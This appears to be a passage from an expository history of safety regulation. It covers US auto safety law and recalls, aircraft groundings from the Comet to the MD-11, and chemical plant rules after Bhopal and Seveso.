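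In 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on traffic safety. When Senator Robert Kennedy questioned General Motors executives, they said the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when it made a profit of $1.7 billion. That November Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had been advising Ribicoff's staff, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. In it he accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous. He began with GM's Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension, he argued, could make the car go out of control in a turn.

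GM hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned his friends and former teachers about his politics and sex life. After reporters exposed the investigation, GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a hearing of Ribicoff's subcommittee on March 22, 1966. The company denied Nader's charge that it had sent women to entrap him, and it later paid him $425,000 to settle a lawsuit. The Senate passed the safety bill by 76 to 0 in June, the House passed its version by 371 to 0 in August, and President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9.

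Crash deaths had never had this effect. Like roof falls in coal mines, car crashes kill a few people at a time, and no single crash could lead to a safety law as the Farmington mine explosion did. The GM affair was sudden and widely publicized, as the crashes were not, and it gave the public someone to blame. The scandal seems to have served as a focusing event, although it harmed only Nader.

The scandal over the detectives may have affected the law's strength more than its existence. Johnson had sent Congress a bill on March 2, three weeks before Roche's apology, but it only allowed the government to set standards, and Congress went on to require them. The mood in Washington also favored such laws. Cornell, Noll and Weingast (1976), in *Safety Regulation*, describe a run of federal laws from the late 1960s on that extended government control over the safety of products and workplaces, so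 the car bill might have passed in some form without the scandal.

Nader's best-known example, the early Corvair, also turned out to be weak. In 1972 a federal investigation found that it was no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars of its time. By then the standards had been in force for four years, and they did not depend on the Corvair.

### Standards and recalls

The act required the federal government to issue standards that were practicable, met a need for safety and were stated in objective terms, so that a test could settle whether a car complied. The first twenty appeared in January 1967 and applied to cars built from 1968. They required seat belts, steering columns that collapse under the driver's weight, padded dashboards and brakes with a backup circuit. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration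 (NHTSA) buys some and tests them. States may not set different standards for a feature that a federal standard covers. This suited companies that sold one model across the country, much as uniform mining laws had suited some coal operators.

The act also required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, and from 1974 they had to repair the defects for free. In a recall, the manufacturer or NHTSA finds a defect in a model, the company notifies owners and dealers, and dealers may not sell new cars of that model until the defect is fixed.

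A recall is therefore a partial halt, since only one model goes off sale. In 1978, for example, Ford agreed to recall 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars whose fuel tanks could rupture and burn in rear-end collisions. No driver had to go without a car for long, so the recall was easy for the public to accept.

A recall is weaker than a mine closure order because owners may keep driving the car, and about a third never bring it in for repair. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that by the mid-1970s NHTSA had largely shifted from writing new standards to ordering recalls, because courts examined its standards closely and tended to uphold its recalls. They consider this a change for the worse because a recall corrects one manufacturer's mistake, while a standard improves every new car.

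Drivers could also defeat a safety standard. Few people wore the seat belts that the first standards required, so NHTSA adopted a rule under which most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974, in the same law that made recall repairs free. Like the rule that failed in Cincinnati, this was one that drivers noticed every time they used the car.

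### Deaths per mile and Peltzman's objection

NHTSA's figures, rounded here, show how deaths changed. The last column gives deaths per 100 million miles driven.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 36,300 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 4.3 |
| 1990 | 44,600 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 41,900 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | 32,700 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 43,200 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 39,300 | 1.2 |

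The death rate fell by nearly four fifths between 1966 and 2024. This alone does not prove that the act worked, because the rate had also fallen by about four fifths between 1921 and 1961, when there were no federal standards. Better roads, better hospitals and more experienced drivers lowered the rate in both periods, and pedestrians' retreat from the street also lowered it in the earlier one.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the most serious case against the act in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975). Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman objected that these studies assumed people would drive as they had before. Drivers give up some safety to save time, he argued, and if a belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less dangerous to them, speeding up adds less risk. They then use some of the added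 protection to drive faster, which endangers people outside the car, whom the devices don't protect.

To test this, Peltzman estimated how deaths between 1947 and 1965 had depended on factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers, and used the result to predict what death rates would have been from 1966 to 1972 without regulation. Actual death rates were no lower than predicted. His national figures also suggested that fewer people had died inside cars but more pedestrians had died, as the theory implies, although a comparison between states did not show this. He concluded that drivers' behavior had almost completely offset the effect of the devices.

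Critics attacked Peltzman's prediction because forecasts of this kind depend heavily on the form of the equation. John Graham and Steven Garber (1984) applied a different but equally plausible form to his data and estimated that the standards saved about 5,000 lives in 1972. Leon Robertson (1981) instead compared death rates in cars built before and after the standards took effect. He estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978 and found no offsetting rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. It was also early to judge the standards in 1972, because many of the cars on the road predated them.

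Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) reached a similar conclusion when they used state seat belt laws to estimate the effects of greater belt use. Deaths fell, and they found no significant sign that belted drivers took more risks, but belts saved clearly fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. Peltzman seems to have been right that engineers can overestimate the benefits of safety measures, but wrong that riskier driving offset nearly all of those benefits.

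NHTSA's own study, by Charles Kahane (2015), estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Kahane compares survival in similar crashes with and without each device. This largely leaves out any extra crashes caused by riskier driving, which was Peltzman's concern, so the true figure could be lower. In 1983, fifteen years after the standards required belts in cars, only about 14% of people in front seats wore one. Use rose after New York passed the first state seat belt use law in 1984 and most other states followed.

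That gives some weight to a criticism by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who argues that American policy after Nader focused too much on vehicles and neglected how people drive. Between 1972 and 2011, annual traffic deaths fell by 41% in the United States and by about 80% in the Netherlands, which also did more to control speed and improve road design. The comparison suggests that the United States could have done a good deal more, though it doesn't show that vehicle standards failed, since Dutch cars improved too.

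### Current rules and deaths

About 39,300 people died on American roads in 2024. NHTSA estimated that deaths in the first half of 2025 were about 8% lower than a year earlier. Pedestrians have done worse than people in cars, with annual pedestrian deaths rising from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,000 by 2022.

Most of the federal standards protect people inside the car. A rule that NHTSA adopted in 2024 also protects pedestrians, requiring nearly all new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for them and for other vehicles by September 2029. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The manufacturers' trade association sued to overturn it in January 2025, arguing that the required performance was not practicable with current technology.

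Speed control has also returned. Since July 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have a system that detects the speed limit and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator. Unlike Cincinnati's 1923 governor, it lets the driver override it or switch it off.

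## Air crashes and the grounding of single aircraft types

Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of one type until someone finds and repairs the fault, whereas owners may keep driving a recalled car. American officials grounded a type in 1931, when airlines carried about half a million passengers a year, and again in 1979, when they carried more than 300 million, but other types kept flying both times.

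### Wooden wings and square windows

On March 31, 1931, a Fokker F-10 of Transcontinental & Western Air lost a wing and crashed near Bazaar, Kansas, killing all eight people on board. One of them was Knute Rockne, the football coach at Notre Dame and one of the best-known men in American sport. Investigators from the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, which also licensed pilots and certified aircraft, offered several explanations before settling on the wing. Moisture had weakened the glue between its layers of wood, and a spar had failed.

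The branch grounded the F-10 for a time and then required more frequent and rigorous inspections. These were expensive because mechanics had to open up the wing to see the joints. Airlines turned to metal aircraft, and within a few years wooden airliners had nearly vanished from American fleets, although no law forbade them. Metal airliners such as the Ford Trimotor were already in service, so the crash probably hastened a change that was coming anyway.

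When Britain's first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, was grounded in 1954, no other passenger jet was in service to replace it. On January 10, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people, and the airline BOAC withdrew the rest of its fleet. Engineers did not know the cause but suspected a fire. They modified the aircraft to guard against that and other possible faults, and flights resumed in March. On April 8, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

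This time engineers looked for the cause before the Comet returned to service. The Royal Navy raised wreckage from the seabed, and government researchers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a water tank, then repeatedly pumped water into the cabin and let it out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window, where the stress was greatest and metal fatigue had opened cracks. De Havilland built a new version with rounded windows and a thicker skin, which began carrying passengers in October 1958. The Boeing 707 entered service the same month and took most of the market.

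### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. Neither aircraft was defective, so grounding a type would have done nothing. The weakness was in air traffic control, which had little radar and no authority over military flights.

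Congress spent more on radar and in 1957 set up a temporary body to plan a better system. In April 1958, an Air Force fighter struck a United Air Lines DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. Another military jet hit an airliner over Maryland a month later. That August, President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and gave it control of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. The two-year delay fits DeLeo and colleagues' argument that several events together have more effect than one alone.

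### The DC-10

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. The engine came away with its pylon, the structure that holds it to the wing, severing hydraulic lines and cutting power to some of the cockpit warnings. Some of the left wing's slats, panels on the front edge that help a wing fly slowly, then retracted. The pilots could not see this. They slowed to the speed their procedures prescribed for an engine failure, but this was too slow for the damaged wing, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed. All 271 people on board died, along with two on the ground.

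On May 28 the FAA first ordered airlines to check the pylons, and it widened the order twice in the following week, according to *Aircraft Accident Report American Airlines, Inc. DC-10-10, N110AA* (1979) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB had telephoned the FAA on June 2 to urge further inspections after American found damage on two more of its DC-10s, and it confirmed the request in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979).

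As reports of cracks kept coming in, the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate on June 6. A type certificate is the government's approval of a design, and airlines cannot fly an aircraft without one. The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* recounts that the FAA had at first opposed a grounding and that a passengers' association had gone to court to get one. The order grounded 138 aircraft at eight American airlines, and groundings by other countries brought the total to about 274. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, called the order "an extreme and unwarranted act."

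Investigators traced the damage to a maintenance shortcut. The manufacturer's manual called for removing the engine first and then the pylon. American's mechanics saved about 200 hours of labor by removing both together with a forklift, but the forklift could not position them precisely enough during reinstallation. The pylon struck its mounting and cracked. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* reports that inspectors found nine more cracked mounts on other DC-10s. Continental Airlines had damaged two aircraft the same way in December 1978 and February 1979, but treated both cases as its own maintenance errors and told neither the manufacturer nor the FAA.

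The FAA restored the DC-10's certificate on July 13, after 37 days. Before flying the planes again, airlines had to inspect the pylons and slats and upgrade the stall warning to use sensors on both wings. They then had to check the pylons every 100 flying hours. The FAA, which had treated design and maintenance as largely separate, also began to consider maintenance when it approved a design. It did not require locks to hold the slats in place until 1982, after two more incidents in which DC-10 engines failed.

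### How a grounding works

A similar accident in 2025 set the same machinery going. On November 4 a UPS freighter lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and 15 people died. It was an MD-11, a type developed from the DC-10. The process has six steps:

1. The NTSB investigates. It is independent of the FAA and writes no safety rules, so it can blame the regulator as freely as the airline. Congress later copied this model in a board for chemical accidents.
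2. The board determines a probable cause, together with any contributing factors. Its purpose is to prevent the next accident, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.
3. It sends recommendations to the FAA, the manufacturer or the airlines. They are not binding, and the board can issue urgent ones before it finishes investigating.
4. The FAA can turn a recommendation, or its own findings, into an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of a type. It normally invites public comment first, but may skip this in an emergency.
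5. If nobody knows the cause, or nobody has a repair, the directive forbids flight.
6. The type returns once the FAA has approved a remedy and the airline has applied it to each aircraft.

These steps often overlap. The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days after the Louisville crash, and six days later it added the DC-10 and related models because their pylons were similar. Its order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), covered 167 American aircraft and stated that the cause was still under investigation. Airlines could fly the planes again only after inspecting them by an FAA-approved method. The agency accepted a procedure from Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and airlines that replaced a structural part could resume flights in May 2026, according to FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*.

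The NTSB had not yet published its final report. The DC-10 had also gone back into service five months before the board adopted its report on the Chicago crash. Regulators can lift a grounding before settling every question of responsibility, but they need to know which part broke and how to keep it from breaking again. The Comet returned to service too soon in 1954 because its engineers had repaired faults they only suspected.

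A grounding depends on a cause that investigators can find and that belongs to one design, part or procedure. They look for it using wreckage, flight recorders and laboratory tests. Because aircraft of a type are nearly identical, investigators who find a crack in one know where to look in the others. Had the Comet's cabin failed for a reason common to every pressurized aircraft, withdrawing the Comet would have protected few people. Regulators also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, when 387 were in service and two crashes had killed 346 people. American airlines could fly it again from late 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software involved.

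In April 2026 Louisville's congressman, Morgan McGarvey, asked the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. The FAA let it return, but UPS had decided to retire its MD-11s. FedEx plans to fly its fleet until 2032, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*, which puts the possible cost of the grounding to FedEx at up to $175 million. That is a heavy loss for one company, but other freighters were available and most customers would hardly have noticed the grounding.

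### The end of passenger airships

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on May 6, 1937. The disaster killed 35 of the 97 people on board and a man on the ground. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire. The Hindenburg's operator then stopped flying passengers on the older Graf Zeppelin, and no airship ever ran a regular long-distance passenger service again.

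American and German investigators agreed that hydrogen leaking from the Hindenburg had caught fire, most likely from an electrical discharge, though nobody proved this. The danger was hard to separate from the technology because hydrogen held the ship up. Switching to helium, which does not burn, would have been the equivalent of a repair, but the United States controlled nearly all of the supply. Congress loosened the export rules after the disaster, but in 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes refused to release the gas. Germany finished another large airship, but it never carried a paying passenger.

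In May 1937 airplanes were replacing airships only over land, though historians often make the claim without that limit. Britain had abandoned airships after its R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, but no airline yet carried paying passengers across the North Atlantic by airplane. The Hindenburg made the crossing in two to three days, about half the time of a fast liner. Pan American's flying boats began regular passenger flights there in 1939 and took about a day.

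Passenger airship service stopped when it did because of the fire and the refusal of helium, and nobody revived it because of the airplane. Even without the fire, passenger airships would probably not have lasted much beyond the Second World War. By the measures used for coal and cars, they were also so little entrenched that a single disaster could end them. Only two were in passenger service in 1937, and the Hindenburg had carried about a thousand people across the North Atlantic the year before. When the service ended, a few wealthy travelers had to go back to ocean liners, and hardly anyone else was affected.

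### The fall in fatal accidents

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 how often passengers on commercial flights worldwide had died in an accident or an attack.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by about 97% in half a century. In 2025 the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted eight fatal accidents in about 39 million flights. They killed 394 people on board, 241 of them in one Air India crash at Ahmedabad.

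Groundings are too rare to explain much of the improvement in air safety. Jet engines became more reliable, radar spread, and pilots trained for emergencies in simulators. Still, several improvements came out of accident investigations. After a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people, Congress required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The gains are also uneven. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk to passengers was more than thirty times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. Weak regulation may account for part of the gap, but poorer countries also have older aircraft and fewer navigation aids.

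### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people aboard died. The jet had a collision alarm, but such alarms do not tell pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground.

There was no faulty aircraft type to ground, as with the Grand Canyon collision. In its probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, not regularly reviewing the route, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Investigators counted more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other near the airport. The board made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's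 *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

The FAA could act quickly on the helicopter route. In March 2025, after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it closed the stretch nearest the airport to most traffic, and in January 2026 it made its restrictions a formal rule. This partial halt covered one activity in one place, and airliners kept landing.

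A nationwide equipment requirement has taken longer. Aircraft near busy airports must already broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they need not carry ADS-B In, the receiver that shows pilots where other aircraft are. The helicopter was not broadcasting, and the military had an exemption for sensitive missions that it also used on training flights. Both houses of Congress passed bills in response, but the bills differed, and leaders did not announce a compromise until December 7, 2026. It would require receivers on civil and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions (Associated Press, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). Routine and training flights would lose the exemption (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The deadline for the receivers is 2031 (Walsh, *Congress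 Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). Congress had yet to vote on the bill, which its sponsors expected to attach to a year-end package.

Critics have long called the FAA a "tombstone agency" that acts only after people die. The parents of the jet's first officer said the risks and many of the solutions were known long before the collision. ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) records that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the collision "100 percent preventable" and said the board had discussed the limits of "see and avoid" for more than fifty years.

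The DC-10 also supports the charge. In 1972, one lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, and landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes, but the FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily instead of issuing a directive. In 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door near Paris, and 346 people died. Before the Louisville crash, Boeing had recommended inspections of the part that later failed, but it understated the danger. Funk (2026) reports in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* that UPS did not require the inspections because Boeing had also said that a failure would not endanger the flight.

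The charge that the FAA acts only after people die is too strong if taken literally. The FAA issues hundreds of airworthiness directives a year, mostly after reports of cracks or malfunctions that have killed nobody. In January 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 for about three months after two battery failures in which no one died. Like the DC-10, the 787 was a single model with a fault that engineers could isolate. The FAA has been slower when the fault lay in its own routes and procedures, or when the remedy required every aircraft owner, including the military, to buy new equipment.

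## Bhopal and the rules for chemical plants

After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, governments mostly required companies to add safeguards around poisonous materials rather than stop storing them. Chemical plants are harder to fix than the DC-10, which airlines could fly again once their mechanics knew which part to inspect. In a chemical plant, the danger often lies in a raw material that stays poisonous however well the equipment works.

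### The leak

The plant belonged to an Indian company in which the American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares. It made insecticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at 39°C and heats up when it mixes with water. Its vapor is heavier than air and stays near the ground.

On the night of December 2, water got into a tank of MIC. Indian investigators blamed the washing of nearby pipes, while Union Carbide has maintained that an employee let the water in deliberately. The plant had several defenses against a leak, and the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes how each failed:

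- Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved it to another area.
- The scrubber, which neutralizes escaping gas, was not running, although its contents were warm the next morning and may have absorbed a little.
- The flare tower, which burns off gas, was out of service because of corroded pipes.
- The water curtain, a spray meant to react with gas in the air, was corroded and too small for a release of this size.

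An operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure at about 11 p.m. Shortly after midnight a safety valve opened, and more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate escaped and spread over the poor neighborhoods around the plant. Many people ran out of their homes into the cloud.

Inspections of the Bhopal plant had found safety problems before the disaster, and managers had been slow to respond. The local government knew about some of these problems but hesitated to enforce stricter standards because it feared losing a large employer.

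Estimates of the death toll run from about 2,300 to more than 20,000, partly because they cover different periods. The first official count was 2,259. The state of Madhya Pradesh later confirmed 3,787 deaths, which is close to the 3,800 immediate deaths that the National Research Council reports. By 2010 the Indian government was using 5,295, a figure based on compensation claims. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 in the following twenty years. The highest totals attribute later deaths from lung disease and other illnesses to the gas, a link that doctors can seldom prove for any one patient. The lowest probably leave out people who died that week and whose families had no documents.

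### Closure, compensation and law in India

The plant never returned to normal production. In mid-December the government let engineers run it for a few days to turn the remaining MIC into insecticide, which they thought safer than moving the chemical. A large part of the city's population left beforehand. Closing the plant cost the country little because the plant had been losing money and running far below capacity, and other factories could supply farmers. India's pesticide industry as a whole kept operating.

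The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 let the central government set standards for hazardous substances and close an offending plant or cut off its water and electricity. An amendment to the Factories Act in 1987 required companies to tell workers and neighbors about dangers. Rules issued in 1989 required safety reports and emergency plans from plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals.

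In December 1985, oleum, a concentrated form of sulfuric acid, leaked from a factory in Delhi. India's Supreme Court held that a company doing hazardous work must pay for any harm it causes, even in cases that older law exempted, such as sabotage by a stranger. But the court let the factory reopen under strict conditions, partly because closing it would have put about 4,000 people out of work.

The victims of Bhopal gained little from these rules. The Indian government took over their claims in 1985 and sued Union Carbide in New York, but an American judge sent the case to India, where the government claimed $3.3 billion. In February 1989 India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million. More than half a million people eventually qualified for compensation, and most of the injured received 25,000 rupees, then a similar amount after 2004. In 2023 the court refused a government request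 to reopen the settlement.

Police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, when he visited Bhopal days after the leak. He left India on bail and never stood trial. In 2010 a court convicted seven Indian managers of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison, but they were released on bail. Contractors removed about 337 tons of toxic waste from the site only in January 2025, and the soil and groundwater are still contaminated.

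Enforcement of the new safety laws has also been uneven. In May 2020 styrene vapor escaped from a tank at the LG Polymers plant in Visakhapatnam and killed about a dozen people. As at Bhopal, the liquid had heated up by reacting with itself, and the cooling system was off for the night. The plant had operated for years without a valid environmental clearance under the 1986 act.

### Institute and the American laws

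Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia, in a plant of similar design. It halted production there after Bhopal and resumed in May 1985, after spending about $5 million on safety improvements. That August another chemical, aldicarb oxime, leaked from the plant, and about 100 people went to the hospital. The leak made it hard to argue that such accidents happened only in poor countries.

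Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Role in Emergency Planning and Notification at Chemical Facilities* explains how it works. A plant that stores 10,000 pounds or more of a hazardous chemical must tell state and local emergency planners and the fire department. For the most dangerous substances, the threshold is generally 500 pounds or less. Many plants must also file public annual reports on the toxic chemicals they handle. The act does not limit how much of a chemical a plant may keep.

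Rules on how companies run their plants took longer. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, which added to the pressure Bhopal had created. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a safety standard protecting workers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules protecting the surrounding public. OSHA issued its process safety management standard in 1992. EPA's risk management rule followed in 1996, more than eleven years after Bhopal.

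The same law created the Chemical Safety Board, modeled on aviation's accident investigators. The U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* gives two main reasons for keeping it independent: an agency that investigates accidents under its own rules tends to look only for violations, and the senators doubted that EPA would use its new powers without outside pressure. They therefore wanted the Board to recommend rules and EPA to answer each recommendation in public. The Board has no enforcement power and did not begin work until 1998.

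### Managing a hazard that is already accepted

OSHA's standard has 14 elements, and EPA's rule for the riskiest plants is nearly identical. Both require companies to manage their hazards systematically but set no limit on acceptable risk.

**Hazard analysis** is a search for ways a process could go wrong. In a common method, a team of engineers and operators goes through the pipes and vessels one by one, asking what would happen if the temperature rose, the flow stopped or the wrong substance got in. They record the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and where the safeguards look weak, they recommend more. For the tank at Bhopal, the team would have had to consider water getting in while the refrigeration was off.

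The **management of change** rule requires a company to review in writing how a change to a working plant's chemicals, procedures or equipment would affect safety, and to train the people affected, before making the change. Like-for-like replacements are exempt. Under this rule, Union Carbide's Indian managers would have had to justify storing MIC without refrigeration before they moved the refrigeration equipment.

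EPA's rule requires companies to disclose a worst-case scenario. A company must assume that its largest vessel of a toxic gas empties within ten minutes in still weather, and that alarms, scrubbers and other active safeguards fail. It then calculates how far the gas could travel and how many people live within that distance. Congress restricted access to these scenarios in 1999, fearing that terrorists would use them to pick targets. People can read them in federal reading rooms but cannot take copies.

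The National Research Council notes that this approach "generally assumes that the chemical hazard risk already exists and is accepted." Applied to Bhopal, the rules would have required Union Carbide to maintain its refrigeration and scrubber, but would have let it keep storing 40 tons of MIC beside a crowded neighborhood. A hazard analysis covers what could go wrong with a tank, but OSHA's standard doesn't require the team to consider whether the company needs the tank.

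Mining law works the same way. Federal inspectors check the air at the coal face, but they don't decide whether the seam should be mined. Legislators write safety rules of this kind after it has been settled, usually without a formal decision, that the activity will continue. The Congressional Research Service begins its overview by calling chemicals and the plants that handle them essential to the American economy. Legislators who believe that will mostly debate how to run the plants.

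The rules give companies some indirect incentive to reduce the hazard itself. A company that cuts its stock of a substance below EPA's threshold escapes the risk management rule, and one that has to publish its stocks may prefer to report smaller ones. But this encourages companies to store less of a substance rather than to choose a different process, and a company can also keep its stock and accept the paperwork.

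The lists of covered chemicals also have gaps. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board reported 167 serious accidents since 1980 involving runaway chemical reactions like the one at Bhopal. The accidents killed more than 100 people, and most involved substances that the rules did not cover. The board asked both agencies to extend their rules, but neither has done so broadly. In 2013 ammonium nitrate, which neither agency's rules covered, exploded at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people.

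### Removing the hazard

The alternative is **inherently safer design**, which the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz began promoting in the 1970s. It means using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one, using it under milder conditions or simplifying the process so that fewer things can fail. A blast wall or an alarm does not count, because it leaves the hazard in place.

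Manufacturers had practical ways to avoid storing methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that leaked at Bhopal. Some made carbaryl, the main insecticide produced at Bhopal, by a route that never produced MIC. In 1985 DuPont started making MIC at its plant in La Porte, Texas, but used it up as it was produced instead of storing it.

Large stocks of MIC remained at Institute for another quarter of a century. In August 2008, when the German company Bayer owned the plant, a vessel in a pesticide unit exploded and killed two workers. Debris flew in several directions, and a tank of MIC stood less than 100 feet away. Congressional investigators concluded that the accident could have caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. Bayer promised in 2009 to cut its stock of MIC by 80%.

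In 2010 Bayer agreed with EPA to phase out aldicarb, an insecticide made with MIC, because residues in food could harm young children. Without aldicarb, the MIC unit had little commercial future, and in January 2011 Bayer announced that production would end the following year. It planned to restart the unit for a final period of production, but residents sued, a federal judge temporarily blocked the restart, and in March 2011 Bayer gave up making MIC at Institute. No safety rule required this. Bayer stopped after the unit's main product had lost its market, neighbors had organized, and a recent accident had shown the danger of the MIC tank.

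Congress has come close to passing a general requirement that high-risk plants consider safer technology. In 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved such a bill, largely to protect the plants from terrorists. The chemical industry lobbied against it, and the full Senate never voted on it. The House passed a similar bill in 2009, but the Senate did not. A few states and counties have gone further. New Jersey requires companies to review safer alternatives, and since 2017 California has required oil refineries to adopt them where feasible.

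EPA's position has changed with each administration. In January 2017 it required some plants to analyze safer technologies, and in 2019 it dropped the requirement. In 2024 it brought back the analysis for refineries and chemical manufacturers. It also required the riskiest of them to carry out at least one protective measure by May 2027. This group included refineries using hydrofluoric acid, plants within a mile of another such plant and plants with a recent accident. Even this rule did not require any plant to remove a hazard, since a dike or a blast wall could satisfy it.

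EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to end these duties for existing plants and keep only the initial analysis for new processes. Its arguments are the ones that have blocked a general requirement for decades:

- **Cost.** The measures would cost about $169 million a year, roughly two thirds of the cost of the whole 2024 rule. Replacing hydrofluoric acid at a single refinery could cost up to $900 million.
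- **Shifted risk.** A new chemical or process brings hazards that its operators don't know. A plant that keeps less of a chemical on site may also need more deliveries by road.
- **Knowledge.** Owners usually understand their own plants better than regulators do.
- **Evidence.** EPA knows of no data showing that the requirement would cut accident costs by the 60% needed to pay for it.

Changing a plant's technology can shift risk elsewhere, which is a good reason not to prescribe one technology for every plant, though detecting such shifts also takes case-by-case analysis. The argument that owners know their own processes is weaker, because Union Carbide knew its process and still stored methyl isocyanate, which others had shown they could do without.

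A larger problem with the 60% figure is that EPA compared the cost with damage from accidents between 2014 and 2023, about $278 million a year at the affected plants. No American plant had an accident on the scale of Bhopal in that decade. Removing a large toxic stock is mainly meant to prevent that kind of very rare catastrophe, so the average leaves out most of the possible benefit. Because nobody can estimate that benefit well, the decision depends heavily on how much weight officials give to an event that has not happened.

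Accident counts provide little evidence for or against the requirements. In 2019 EPA noted that places with similar requirements, including New Jersey, did not have lower accident rates than the rest of the country. In 2022 it concluded that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to prove anything. EPA now points out that most accidents affecting people or property off site happened at plants that the 2024 requirements would not cover. But the 662 plants they would cover were 6% of the total and had 27% of those accidents, partly because a recent accident was one of the reasons for including a plant.

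### Europe's Seveso directives

Europe began writing safety rules for chemical plants before Bhopal. In July 1976 a chemical plant in northern Italy released dioxin over the town of Seveso. Nobody died immediately, but officials evacuated more than 700 people, and tens of thousands of animals died or were slaughtered. The European Community adopted its first Seveso directive in 1982 and tightened it after Bhopal. The current version dates from 2012 and covers about 12,000 sites.

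Like the American rules, the European Union's Seveso Directive requires companies to analyze hazards, plan for emergencies and inform their neighbors. It goes further by requiring governments to forbid a plant to operate if its safety measures are seriously deficient, and to consider the distance between dangerous sites and homes when they plan new building. After an explosion at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse killed about 30 people in 2001, France bought out some households near hazardous plants. Moving residents protects them better than warning them, but it leaves the hazard in place.

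### Accident rates and the American rules in 2025 and 2026

Plants covered by EPA's rule reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of plants also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the rate dropped from about 12 accidents per 1,000 plants to about 7. It is unclear how much of this drop the rules caused. Companies first filed accident histories under the rule in 1999, and no comparable national count exists for the years before Bhopal. The worst accidents are also too rare to show a trend.

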